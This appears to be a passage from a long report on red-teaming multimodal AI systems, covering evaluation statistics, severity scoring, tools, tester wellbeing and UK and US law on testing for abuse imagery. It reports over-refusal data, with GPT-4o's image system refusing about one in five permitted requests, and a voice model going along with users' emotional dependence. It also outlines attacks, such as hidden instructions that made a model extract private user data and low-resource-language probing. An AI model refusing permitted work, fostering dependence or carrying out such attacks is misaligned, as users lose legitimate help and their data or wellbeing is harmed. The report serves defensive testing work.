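OpenAI did not adjust these results for the number of comparisons. Ten rows, three outcomes and two new models make 60 comparisons. If nothing had changed, about three would look significant by chance, but twelve did. The comparisons are not independent, since more safe pictures usually means fewer blocked ones, but chance is unlikely to explain all twelve.

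The two zeros for extremism, which look like the best results in the table, may come from as few as 39 prompts. OpenAI does not give the number, so this is inferred from the published percentages, which would also fit multiples of 39. With 39 prompts, Sunburst would have produced 33 safe pictures, six blocked ones and no violations that reached the user, while Images 2.0 would have produced 30 safe pictures, eight blocked ones and one violation that reached the user.

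To find how high the true failure rate could be, suppose it is p, and look for the value at which 39 clean results in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/39) ≈ 7.4%

Zero failures in 39 prompts are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 7% on prompts of this kind. With zero failures in 78 prompts, the limit would be about 3.8%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a team would need 299 prompts without a failure. To show that it is below one in a million, the team would need about 3 million.

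If there were only 39 prompts, the comparison with Images 2.0 could not have detected any improvement, because Images 2.0 would have failed on just one. Even with no prompts on which only the newer model failed, McNemar's test would reach significance only with at least six on which only Images 2.0 failed (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). The fourfold fall for sexual images is also based on very few failures. Those percentages fit a sample of 193, with four failures for Images 2.0 and one for Sunburst.

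Rates from different tests are even harder to compare. In April, 27 of the 3,112 images from Images 2.0's instant mode were violations that both layers missed, a rate of 0.9%. In September, OpenAI reported a rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. It cautions that the September findings apply only to a fixed set of prompts and the configurations it tested. The new model, Sunburst, did slightly better than Images 2.0 in the only direct comparison, but a reader who compared its 1.09% with April's 0.9% might conclude that it was worse.

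### How bad a failure is

An unsafe-output rate gives the same weight to a gory cartoon and a fake nude of a real person, so severity needs to be judged separately. Oathout and colleagues base it on two scores, one for what the user asked for and one for how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. Graders set the second score by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives working code only has to find a target, but one who receives an explanation also has to write the code.

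Together, the scores determine whether a finding is critical, high or medium. A working scanner for security holes is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but critical if the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, because an attacker can split a job into parts that each look harmless. They also disregard cover stories and score what the user actually requests.

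This scheme would work well for a diagram that explains how to make a poison, because an expert can judge what the reader would still need to know. It works poorly for a sexualised picture of a real person, which does harm without any further step. For likenesses and voices, graders would do better to ask who could be hurt, how convincing the output is and how far it is likely to spread before anyone can withdraw it.

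Scoring the request also causes problems when the user meant no harm. In the ChatGPT weakness the BBC reported, a light-hearted request could produce graphic violence. A scale on which severity rises with harmful intent would rate that picture as less severe than the same picture produced by an openly violent request, although the user who made the light-hearted request had no warning. Microsoft's red team judged accidental harm to be probably worse. A team testing a consumer product should therefore score the effect on the person who sees or hears the output, even when the request was innocent.

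Red teams should report frequency and severity separately. A developer may reasonably release a model that makes a tasteless joke in 1% of hostile tests. Producing CSAM at the same rate would be a reason not to release it, and a combined score could hide that difference.

### Real users and synthetic speech

Even a well-measured rate applies only to requests like those in the test. OpenAI ran GPT-Live-1 and the model behind its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, on the same two test sets, one from consenting users' recordings and one of synthetic speech. Each pair of scores below lists the older model first, and a higher score means safer behavior.

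| Category | Real users' prompts | Synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |

GPT-Live-1 did better in every category on synthetic prompts, but its score for emotional reliance fell on real ones, though not by a statistically significant amount. The pattern was similar for a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, whose score stayed at 0.78 on real prompts and rose from 0.72 to 0.89 on synthetic ones.

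The two sets share a name but test different things. OpenAI introduced the emotional-reliance measure for GPT-5, a text model, to detect content that violates its policies on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. For GPT-Live, OpenAI generated the synthetic prompts from its safety policies, so they tend to present clear risks. Real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep steering the model towards an unsafe answer. Emotional dependence probably develops gradually, with no single sentence that the model should refuse. A model could therefore learn to handle the clear cases and still go along with a lonely user's growing dependence ten minutes into a call.

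OpenAI adds that failures on the real prompts can be subtler and less severe, so a score of 0.82 there does not necessarily mean more harm than 0.91 on the synthetic set. But the fall is harder to dismiss because OpenAI built each category of real prompts around cases in which the older models had not yet given ideal answers. This selection favours a new model, because some of the old model's poor answers were due to chance rather than lasting faults. GPT-Live-1 scored lower despite that advantage, in an area that red teamers had already marked as a priority. The sensible response is to collect more real conversations about emotional reliance and test again.

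Neither set measures how common these failures are in ordinary use, because OpenAI made both deliberately difficult. For the text model GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguishes offline tests, which are close to a worst case, from online measurements, which can track how common a risk is among live users and whether their behaviour is changing.

The recordings may also have contributed less than the label "real users" suggests. OpenAI describes transcribing the audio, generating the model's response and then evaluating it, but doesn't make clear whether the model received the recording or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test didn't cover how the model responds to real voices. Slurred speech, a long pause or a second person whispering answers could all change what a safe reply would be, and most transcripts would leave them out.

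Synthetic speech loses some of the same information. OpenAI acknowledged in its work on GPT-4o that such speech may not represent the intonation, emotion, background noise and overlapping voices of actual calls. Mathematical equations and code also convert badly to speech, so OpenAI avoided tasks that relied on them or rewrote the prompts. If the synthesiser garbles a sentence, the model may answer the wrong question and be marked down for a fault in the test.

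Scoring only the transcript of a spoken reply loses information. This could be a serious gap when testing for emotional reliance, because a warm or flirtatious tone may encourage attachment even when the words are unobjectionable. A team can measure the loss by having some people score the audio and others score the transcripts. If the listeners find more violations, the transcripts leave out something that matters. Before relying on an automated judge of audio, the team also needs to compare its scores with those of listeners, across accents and languages.

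### Refusal as a failure

Refusing a legitimate request is also a failure, but the Images 2.5 test cannot detect it, because every prompt in that test is hostile. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.5 and GPT-Live give no over-refusal rate.

For the system card on GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI tested the generator first with only the filters on requests and images, then with the chat model also able to refuse requests. The table converts the card's scores into failure rates, listed first without and then with the chat model's refusals.

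| Source of prompts | Unsafe output | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

On the human red teamers' prompts, the extra refusals reduced unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, unsafe output fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, but over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%, so the system refused about one in five permitted requests. The value of this trade-off depends on how severe the prevented images were, which the rates do not measure.

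Over-refusal was rare in the real-world scenarios. It probably affects mainly people whose legitimate requests resemble attacks, such as history teachers and crime novelists. The real-world scenarios also had the highest rate of unsafe output, even though the other two sets were meant to break the system. A team therefore cannot assume that the failure rate in its hostile tests is an upper limit for normal use.

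Oathout and colleagues test for over-refusal by writing four prompts on one topic and checking whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. For an image editor, testers could keep one photograph of a consenting adult and vary the edit, from correcting the colours to removing the person's clothes. A system that refuses or allows every version is responding to the photograph, not to the requested edit.

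### Turning a finding into a regression test

After outside testers finished testing GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI turned thousands of their adversarial conversations into automated evaluations and ran the safety stack on them again. This let it measure violations and over-refusals on the same conversations. This is a form of regression testing, which repeats old tests to check whether a change has brought back an old fault or caused a new one.

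OpenAI also generated thousands of synthetic conversations from its policies, some with uploaded images. The overall results were similar to those from human testers, which made OpenAI more confident that its policies were working consistently. But the results differed more for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, where the filters alone let through 8.6% of the human testers' attempts and 4.1% of the synthetic ones. A developer with only the synthetic set would have underestimated that problem by about half.

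Some categories in the converted set are very small. The illicit activity instructions category has only 25 human-made examples, with a safety score of 0.999. Twenty-five pass-or-fail results cannot average 0.999, since a single failure would give 0.96, so the score must involve some finer grading or adjustment. Even 25 passes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 11%.

To make a finding repeatable, a team has to save the whole conversation, any uploaded images or audio, the model version, the active safeguards and the rule the output broke. After a fix, it has to replay the case more than once, because a fault that appeared in one attempt out of ten would not appear in a single replay 90% of the time, even if the fix did nothing. The team needs 29 replays without the fault to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen below 10%.

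Long conversations are harder to replay because each of the tester's messages responded to something the old model had said. If the new model answers the first message differently, the second may no longer make sense, and the new model may pass only for that reason. Testers can keep the earlier turns, including the old model's replies, unchanged, or they can have a person or a program continue the attack from the point where the replies diverge. OpenAI does something similar to the first in its offline tests for GPT-5.1, which typically start from long conversations that already contain bad behaviour by previous models.

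The team should also save close variants of each attack, because a fix that stops the original may not stop them. Mindgard's researchers said small changes could still get round OpenAI's fix for ChatGPT, TechCentral.ie reports. For speech, the variants should include different speakers. OpenAI sometimes reused its red-team data for GPT-4o to test whether its safeguards worked across a variety of voices. The team should withhold some variants from the people who build the fix, so that they cannot tune the system to the test. To check that the fix does not block legitimate requests, the team should also include one that closely resembles each attack.

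## The skills a team needs and what can be automated

A team can save and replay only the failures that someone on it has recognised. A tester who can't read Arabic may approve a picture with an Arabic slur painted on a wall in the background, and replaying the test later won't reveal the mistake. A team can decide which skills it needs by asking what it would miss without each one.

| Skill | A failure the team would miss without it |
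|---|---|
| Offensive security | An uploaded video makes the server reveal internal data, although the model behaves perfectly |
| Machine learning | A small model looks safe only because it could not read the attack |
| Image and audio processing | An instruction becomes legible only after the software shrinks the picture |
| Media forensics | The watermark in a fake recording disappears when someone plays it over the telephone |
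| Subject expertise | A chemistry diagram contains a correct and dangerous detail |
| Languages and culture | A gesture in the picture is an insult in one country and meaningless in another |
| Child safety | A picture without nudity still sexualises a child |
| Psychology | A kind-sounding reply deepens a caller's despair |
| Experiment design | An apparent improvement between two versions is due to chance |

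One person can have several of these skills. A course or certificate is useful evidence of multimodal skill only if it makes candidates find failures in pictures, recordings or video, because someone could pass an exam on text jailbreaks without ever having listened to a cloned voice.

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries for GPT-4o, and it lists 26 fields of expertise among them, including chemistry, law, child safety, persuasion and anthropology. Two of the fields, biometrics (measuring faces, voices and other physical traits) and steganography (hiding information inside something else, such as a picture), are especially relevant to a multimodal model. Media forensics and speech processing are not on the list, though it may be incomplete. The testers described their own expertise, and OpenAI does not link particular findings to particular fields, so it is unclear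 from the list which kinds of expertise were useful.

### Technical skills and how they combine

A tester who only writes prompts will miss some serious flaws. In one case that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, outside researchers used token lengths to reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. To find this flaw, the researchers had to think of examining the network traffic. Only a more secure way of sending data could fix it, because the flaw was in how the replies were sent, not in the model.

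Knowledge of machine learning helps a team choose attacks and understand why some fail. For example, larger models can often decode text in unusual encodings that smaller models cannot. Testing a small model with such text wastes time, and testers who don't know why the attack failed may think safety training stopped it.

Image attacks do not always require advanced mathematics. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 phishing pages that got past an automated detector and may have been designed to do so. The attackers used simple edits, such as cropping, masking and stretching logos. They needed a sense of which details the detector relied on and which changes a human victim would overlook.

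Some attacks require several skills. In one Microsoft operation, prompts in a language with relatively little text online revealed functions inside the product. The team then used hidden instructions to make the model write a program that called those functions and extracted private user data. A linguist might have found the functions without knowing what to do with them, and a security specialist might not have thought of changing the language.

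Good experiment design stops a team from repeating its favourite attacks. *STAR* (2024), a method for red teaming text models, gives testers instructions with up to five randomly chosen details. For example, a tester might have to make the model break a particular rule about a particular demographic group. Using this method, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations averaging about 16 turns. A multimodal team could add language and input type to the random details, so that testers also try combinations they might not think of, such as noisy speech in Slovenian.

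### Does AI red teaming belong within cybersecurity?

Sinha and colleagues argue that security red teams and AI red teams each lack what the other has. In the literature review they cite, all 99 papers on AI red teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of the security papers did. But the AI papers left out preparation, scanning, vulnerability analysis and the exploitation of conventional software flaws.

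These findings describe published papers, and practice can differ. In Microsoft's video-processing case, the testers scanned the services the application used, then exploited an ordinary software flaw. At least one AI red team therefore does work that none of the 99 papers reported.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red teaming should become a specialised form of cyber red teaming. AI products combine models with conventional software, and components that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so a team that tests only the models or only the software will miss attacks that use both. Security teams also have established ways of planning tests, reporting flaws and sharing tools, whereas many AI tools are research code that nobody maintains regularly. After researchers told OpenAI about a weakness that let people extract training data, OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models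 with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented this. Security red teams have also adapted to earlier technologies, including the internet and cloud computing.

People who think AI is fundamentally different from other software object that security's methods would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction, but this does not address harm that occurs without an attacker. They also say that security red teams are mainly concerned with harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation. That focus could overlook harm to people such as a woman in a fake nude image, who may have no connection with the organisation that made the generator.

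Bullwinkel and colleagues note that conventional security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rank by severity, while harmful content is often none of these. A team used to security flaws may discard a disturbing reply that it cannot reproduce, or rank it below a minor data leak because the team has an established severity scale for leaks.

A security-led team might also consult other specialists too late. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists, sociologists and other specialists if the goals of an exercise cover social or psychological harm. But the security specialists may leave such harm out of the goals before anyone consults a psychologist.

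Sinha and colleagues are right about methods, but their definition of red teaming is too narrow. Any team that tests a product should scan its software and plan the exercise as carefully as a security team would. For a service that processes uploaded videos, a security red team with a machine-learning specialist may be almost enough. For a voice assistant or an image generator, people who understand how such products can harm users should help set the goals from the start, whichever department the team is in.

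### Do testers' backgrounds change what they find?

Bullwinkel and colleagues, from Microsoft's red team, give three reasons for keeping people involved: subject expertise, cultural competence and emotional intelligence. Language models can judge whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content, but they are less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. In several operations, the team had to ask specialists about content that neither its testers nor a model could assess. Testers need cultural competence because, besides translating, they may have to redefine harm for another country's politics and customs. Emotional intelligence includes noticing one's own reactions, and the team wants testers to ask whether an output makes them uncomfortable.

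Conversations with users in distress can require all three. In early 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that Microsoft was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to develop guidelines for testing these conversations. The guidelines include scenarios for testers to play, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and a list of possible harms to the user, ranked by severity. For a voice product, the guidelines would also need recorded examples, because the same sentence can sound caring or impatient.

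There is good evidence that people's backgrounds affect how they judge pictures. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people from 30 groups, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 generated images for harm, with each person rating about 50. The average differences were small. Where a probability of 0.5 would mean no difference, a woman gave a higher score than a man with a probability of 0.55, and a Black rater gave a higher score than a white rater with a probability of 0.57.

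Small differences between groups of raters can still change whether an image is flagged. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would usually flag and everyone else would usually pass. Of the 450 images in the bias category, Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that the other raters passed.

The researchers compared the diverse raters' judgments with conventional checks by a panel trained in safety policy and two automatic classifiers. Each check missed a large share of the bias images that the diverse raters considered harmful. All three passed 307 of the 450 bias images (68%), compared with 38% of the sexually explicit images and 35% of the violent ones. These rates probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers deliberately chose images that had divided earlier raters. They also did not know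 the policy panel's backgrounds, so they could not separate the effect of its training from that of its members' experience.

Voting can override specialist knowledge. Suppose one person in 20 recognises a hateful symbol. A random panel of five has only about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including anyone who recognises it, and the others might outvote that person. *STAR* reduces this problem by choosing annotators from the group the attack targets and using medical professionals or fact-checkers for their own subjects. If two annotators differ by two or more steps on the rating scale, an arbitrator reads their reasons and rates the conversation again.

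These studies concern how people judge material, which is only part of a tester's job. Rastogi and colleagues used only images that participants in a public contest had already found. Someone who recognises a stereotype probably also knows better how to provoke it, but that needs its own test. Researchers could give testers from different backgrounds the same system and the same amount of time, then compare the confirmed failures each group found. They should include speech, which neither study covers, because a native listener may notice a mocking accent that others take for an ordinary voice.

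### Variation, repetition and scoring

Testing tools mainly automate three jobs: varying an attack, repeating it and scoring the results. Microsoft's PyRIT can translate or disguise a request, continue a conversation over several turns and record everything. According to AppSec Santa, a guide to security software, PyRIT supports text, images, audio and video, and can test products through a web browser.

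A tool can handle a media file without scoring it. An example in PyRIT's *Multi-Modal Targets* translates a request for help with a crime into Spanish, sends it to a speech generator and saves the audio. It then reports the result as "unknown" because it has no scorer. PyRIT does have scorers for media, but the team has to choose one and check it against human judgement.

garak, an open-source scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, concentrates on text. Its developers call its tests probes, and most of those they list cover problems such as leaked data, harmful text and invented facts. The group for agents and multimodal models has one probe for images, one for audio and none for video. Development is active, with releases in May, August and September 2026, according to Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar*, which advises against making release decisions on garak's scores alone. Aracan (2026), in *Red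 team your AI model with garak*, introduces the tool to developers with a prompt-injection test of a company chatbot. That is a sensible first test for a text product, but it would not detect a failure that appears only in pictures or sound.

In July, Dreadnode (2026), which makes red-teaming software, added support for image, audio and video testing. Dreadnode's *Multimodal Red Teaming* explains that the software alters each part of a combined input separately. If the response contains more than one modality, a separate scorer rates each one, and the highest score becomes the overall result. A harmful picture therefore counts as a failure even if its caption is harmless.

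This rule also increases false alarms. If three scorers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless outputs and their errors are independent, the software would flag about 14% (1 − 0.95³) of harmless responses that contain all three modalities. Scoring each modality separately can also miss harm that arises only when they are combined. A photograph of two people leaving a shop and a recorded voice saying "These are the thieves" are each harmless alone, but together they may defame two innocent people.

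A model that imitates people from different groups is not yet a good substitute for a diverse panel. Rastogi and colleagues gave a small multimodal model a demographic description and asked it to rate the images as such a person would. Adding the description raised the correlation with the real ratings from about 0.02 to 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A larger model might do better, but a team would have to test it against real people.

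Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, find that automated red teaming remains weak on languages other than English, multimodal attacks, automated judging, and agents that act over many steps. In one study they cite, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed changed by up to 24 percentage points with changes such as a different writing style. A team could therefore mistake a change in a model's style for an improvement in its safety.

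The review is more useful for understanding these problems than for judging how much research exists on them. For at least one database, its search accepted any open-access computer science paper in English whose abstract contained a term as general as "automated". The search also left out arXiv, the preprint server where much AI research first appears. Of the 4,340 papers the review kept, 522 (12%) mention multimodal work, but many of those may have little to do with red teaming.

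### Agents as red-teamers

Agents can automate more of a tester's job, including deciding what to try next. Srivastava and colleagues describe ARMs, an agent from 2025 that attacks vision-language models with more than ten strategies. It mostly uses the strategy that has worked best so far, but sometimes picks one at random in case another works better. Their review reports large gains in both the success and variety of attacks, but gives no figures. It also covers systems that attack image and video generators and use the results to improve their prompts.

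An agent like this can try far more combinations than a person, but what it learns depends on the judge that scores its attempts. If the judge does not recognise an insulting gesture, the agent gets no reward for producing one and moves away from the requests that would have exposed the failure. Running it for longer may not help. People therefore need to review a sample of the attempts the agent abandoned, as well as its successes, and to supply new strategies. Agents also have the language problem, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that greater scale will not solve it because the agents use models with the same bias towards English.

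One recommendation is to automate most testing and save human experts for the most complex or novel attacks. This works well for known attacks with obvious results. In multimodal testing, people should also review outputs that seem ordinary, because a reply to a distressed caller or a picture containing a local insult may need human judgement even when the request was simple.

### The psychological cost of testing

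Automation reduces the number of disturbing outputs that people have to see, but in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) expect people to be left with the material that automated tools handle poorly, which could be more extreme. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds that automation may make the remaining human work less visible and divert resources from the wellbeing of the people who do it.

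Much of the evidence on psychological harm comes from content moderators, who review disturbing material for online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors. It also studied 45 people in the United States, a mix of moderators, data labellers and technical support staff. About 26% of the moderators in each sample had probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and between 42% and 49% had probable depression. For comparison, the paper cites a PTSD rate of about 4% among people exposed to potentially traumatic events.

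Moderators in the American sample were about eight times as likely as the other workers to have a current mood disorder, based on clinical interviews. The sample had only 45 people, so the ratio is imprecise, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Red-teamers face an additional hazard because they often have to play the abuser. Pendse and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the character was not real. They reacted even when the character communicated only in text, but more strongly when they could see and hear it. Testing voices and video may therefore be harder on people than testing text. Red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks, but other research found that the better people were at the work, the worse they felt about themselves.

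Research on moderators supports some protections better than others. *HateBuffer* (2025) summarises studies in which greyscaling and blurring images improved moderators' emotional responses without reducing their accuracy. But *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) warns that blurring often hides important information. A tester could start with a small, grey, blurred picture and reveal only as much as they need to reach a verdict, though they may need the full image to judge a likeness or a small symbol. The long-term benefit is uncertain. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* notes that previous research had not measured intrusive memories, which contribute to continuing distress.

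Moderators also report that disturbing media affects them much more with the sound on, so some mute it. Someone testing a voice assistant can't always do that, because the harm may be in the tone. The tester can read a transcript first and skip the recording if the words alone are enough to judge the response.

There is better evidence for support from colleagues than for pleasant distractions. In research that Pendse and colleagues review, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those with access to mental health services. Using the services was not significantly associated with lower distress, but this does not show that treatment fails, since the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook and Cai (2022) showed more than 300 experienced moderators pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks from judging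 text posts. The pictures did little to counter the accumulated strain, and people who had moderated for longer had stronger negative reactions.

Researchers disagree about how much the amount of disturbing material matters. Earlier surveys found that distress rose with exposure. Gauthier and colleagues argue that exposure alone does not explain the risk. They found more depression among people who rated their workplace culture poorly, though depression may also lead people to rate their workplace more harshly. Gauthier and colleagues recommend both limits on daily exposure and a supportive team, and an employer has good reason to provide both.

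Pendse and colleagues suggest protecting testers who play abusive characters through de-roling, the set routines actors use to separate themselves from a part after a performance. A tester could use a different computer profile for hostile characters, then discuss with colleagues how playing them felt. Pendse and colleagues propose these routines by analogy with other professions and have not tested them on red teams.

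Confidentiality agreements can discourage such conversations, even though they may cover only the flaws testers find and not how the work affected them. Many red-teamers also work on short contracts without health insurance. Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to be able to disengage when they need to, which is harder for a contractor paid only for completed tasks.

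## What testers may lawfully do

If a tester gets a chatbot to help with a scam, they can save the reply, show it to colleagues and repeat the test after a fix. But a tester who gets an image generator to produce CSAM may commit a crime by making the image, and another by keeping it as evidence. Good intentions are not necessarily a defence. Even a test for adult nudity could produce an illegal image by accident.

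*Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2025), a letter from a British Home Office minister, describes companies as "legally blocked" from testing for child sexual abuse material, or at significant legal risk if they try. Developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. Offenders ignore the law, so they can learn more about a model's weaknesses than its developers can.

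### The UK's testing defence

In November 2025, the British government proposed a legal defence for authorised testers. It became law the following April as section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets the Secretary of State provide the defence through regulations. The testing must have one of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which would suit a program found on an offenders' forum. The second is to learn whether anyone could use the technology that way, which would suit an ordinary image generator before its release.

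The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. Ministers could also authorise people in their own departments. AISI expects the government to choose only "a small number of organisations".

An earlier draft of the power covered only child abuse image generators. The final version is much broader. The table groups the offences the power covers in England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists.

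| Material | Acts the defence could cover |
|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | Making, possessing or distributing them |
| Child sexual abuse image generators | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying one |
| Guidance on abusing children | Possessing it |
| Intimate images of adults | Creating or requesting a fake one, or sharing one, without consent |
| Extreme pornography | Possessing it |
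| Other obscene or indecent material | Publishing it, or sending it over a public network |

Because the list includes written guidance, the defence could also protect someone testing whether a text model gives advice on grooming. No offence on the list specifically covers imitating a voice.

The second row will matter to red teams that work with open models. Under the new generator offence, anyone who adapts a program for creating such images could face up to five years in prison. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse, not at AI developers. But the offence's wording might also cover a tester who fine-tuned an open model to see how easily an offender could do it. The offence has its own defence for acts done to prevent or investigate crime, but the accused has to prove that purpose. An authorisation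 granted in advance would be much safer protection.

The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and charge testers fees to cover the government's costs. They can also make breaking a condition an offence punishable by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations but not each authorisation. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) defends this arrangement on the grounds that the conditions will be technical and the list of testers may have to change quickly.

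AISI and the Home Office plan to consult experts on safeguards against leaks, limits on what testers may do, and protection for testers' wellbeing. Red teams still need to know whether they may keep an illegal image to check a later fix, whether each new version of a model needs fresh permission, and whether a tester who breaks a condition would only be fined or would also lose the defence.

The testing provisions came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to create the defence. There is no sign that the government has made the regulations or authorised anyone. Until it does, a developer who runs such a test has no more protection than before. The generator offence was also not yet in force as of late August.

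Even a complete British scheme would apply only to offences under UK law, so a company with staff in London and California could not assume that an authorisation in London protected an American colleague who opened the same file.

### The United States

Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that no US federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce CSAM. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws against possessing CSAM. These exemptions protect testers only from state prosecution, because the stricter federal laws still apply.

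Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, explained in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the US First Amendment protects some of this AI-generated material but not, for example, faked pornographic images of teenage girls. But testers can't be sure before running a test which kind of image the model will produce, or whether a face in it will resemble a real child's. Pfefferkorn also expected platforms to report all such images, legal or not, so an outside tester could be reported to the authorities.

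Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would let technology companies test their models for this weakness without fear of prosecution. The proposal draws on computer security, where researchers who found security holes used to risk charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That risk discouraged them from reporting the holes. In 2022, the Department of Justice adopted a policy of not charging "good-faith security research" under that law. Pfefferkorn thinks that developers who test for CSAM face the same deterrent, and that removing it would make widely used models safer.

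The department could publish a similar assurance for CSAM testing, or a president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker than a law, but a later administration could withdraw it. A company could negotiate a private agreement with the department, but Pfefferkorn points out that this would not work for a whole industry. Of these options, only an act of Congress would be a safe basis for a developer's long-term testing programme.

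Pfefferkorn says a safe harbour faces political resistance because some people in Washington see it as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment. The Grok episode strengthened both this view and the case for a safe harbour. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, includes an estimate that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days. Newser reports that Pfefferkorn afterwards called on Congress to hold immediate hearings and start work on a safe harbour.

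No federal bill to give testers legal protection appears to be pending in late 2026. The nearest is a bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim on screening AI training data for CSAM, which would protect companies that follow its guidelines in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. That would help a company that finds illegal images in its training data, but the bill does not address images that a finished model generates. PolicyRisk's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would bar federal agencies from using AI that generates such material. It would also require NIST to produce benchmarks and tests quickly, which raises the question of who could lawfully run them.

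Other proposals would increase liability. MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026) reports that in June two senators moved to attach several bills to the annual defence bill. One would let victims sue companies that host CSAM, and others would create criminal liability for people who make and spread it, including with AI. Such measures give developers more reason to test their models, but without an exception for testing, they could also make testing legally riskier.

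### Abuse, victims and compulsory testing

Offenders could abuse any exemption by posing as safety researchers. Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would make the excuse harder to use, but it would also exclude independent researchers, who are more likely to test a model whose developer has no interest in safety. The British scheme handles this better because ministers can authorise a charity to examine models it did not make. However, a small number of testers cannot examine every image model and every update.

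The harm to victims is a more serious objection. Mithani reports that offenders generate many abuse images with open models whose training data included pictures of real abuse. A test on such a model could produce a new image derived from the abuse of a real child. The factsheet describes a web page that linked to models trained on the likenesses of 128 named victims. These victims have good reason to object to anyone making another image, even in a secure laboratory.

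Testers can design the test to reduce this harm. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 attempts without a failure, but testers can run them one at a time and stop at the first failure, which is enough to send the model back for repair. The test then creates at most one illegal image. Testers would not learn how often the model fails, but a developer hardly needs to know the rate before acting on this kind of failure. Testers should also never use the likeness of a real child. With those limits, the case for testing is stronger than the case against it, because a released model with the same weakness could produce thousands of images.

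Child-protection groups, by contrast, complain that the British law does too little. A policy manager at the children's charity NSPCC said in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) that testing "cannot be optional". In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), the IWF likewise welcomes permission to test but calls for a legal requirement to test every AI system before release. A voluntary scheme attracts only companies that already care about the problem.

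The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* amendment paper sets out a proposal by Baroness Kidron and three other members of the House of Lords to make providers of online services assess the risk that people could use the service to create such images. A provider regulated under the Online Safety Act that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom, the communications regulator. According to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, the proposal also gave companies 14 days to reduce the risk, and put those outside the Online Safety Act under the National Crime Agency. The generator provisions in the final Act don't include this duty. When asked in early 2026 about making tests a legal requirement, a minister made no commitment but replied that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

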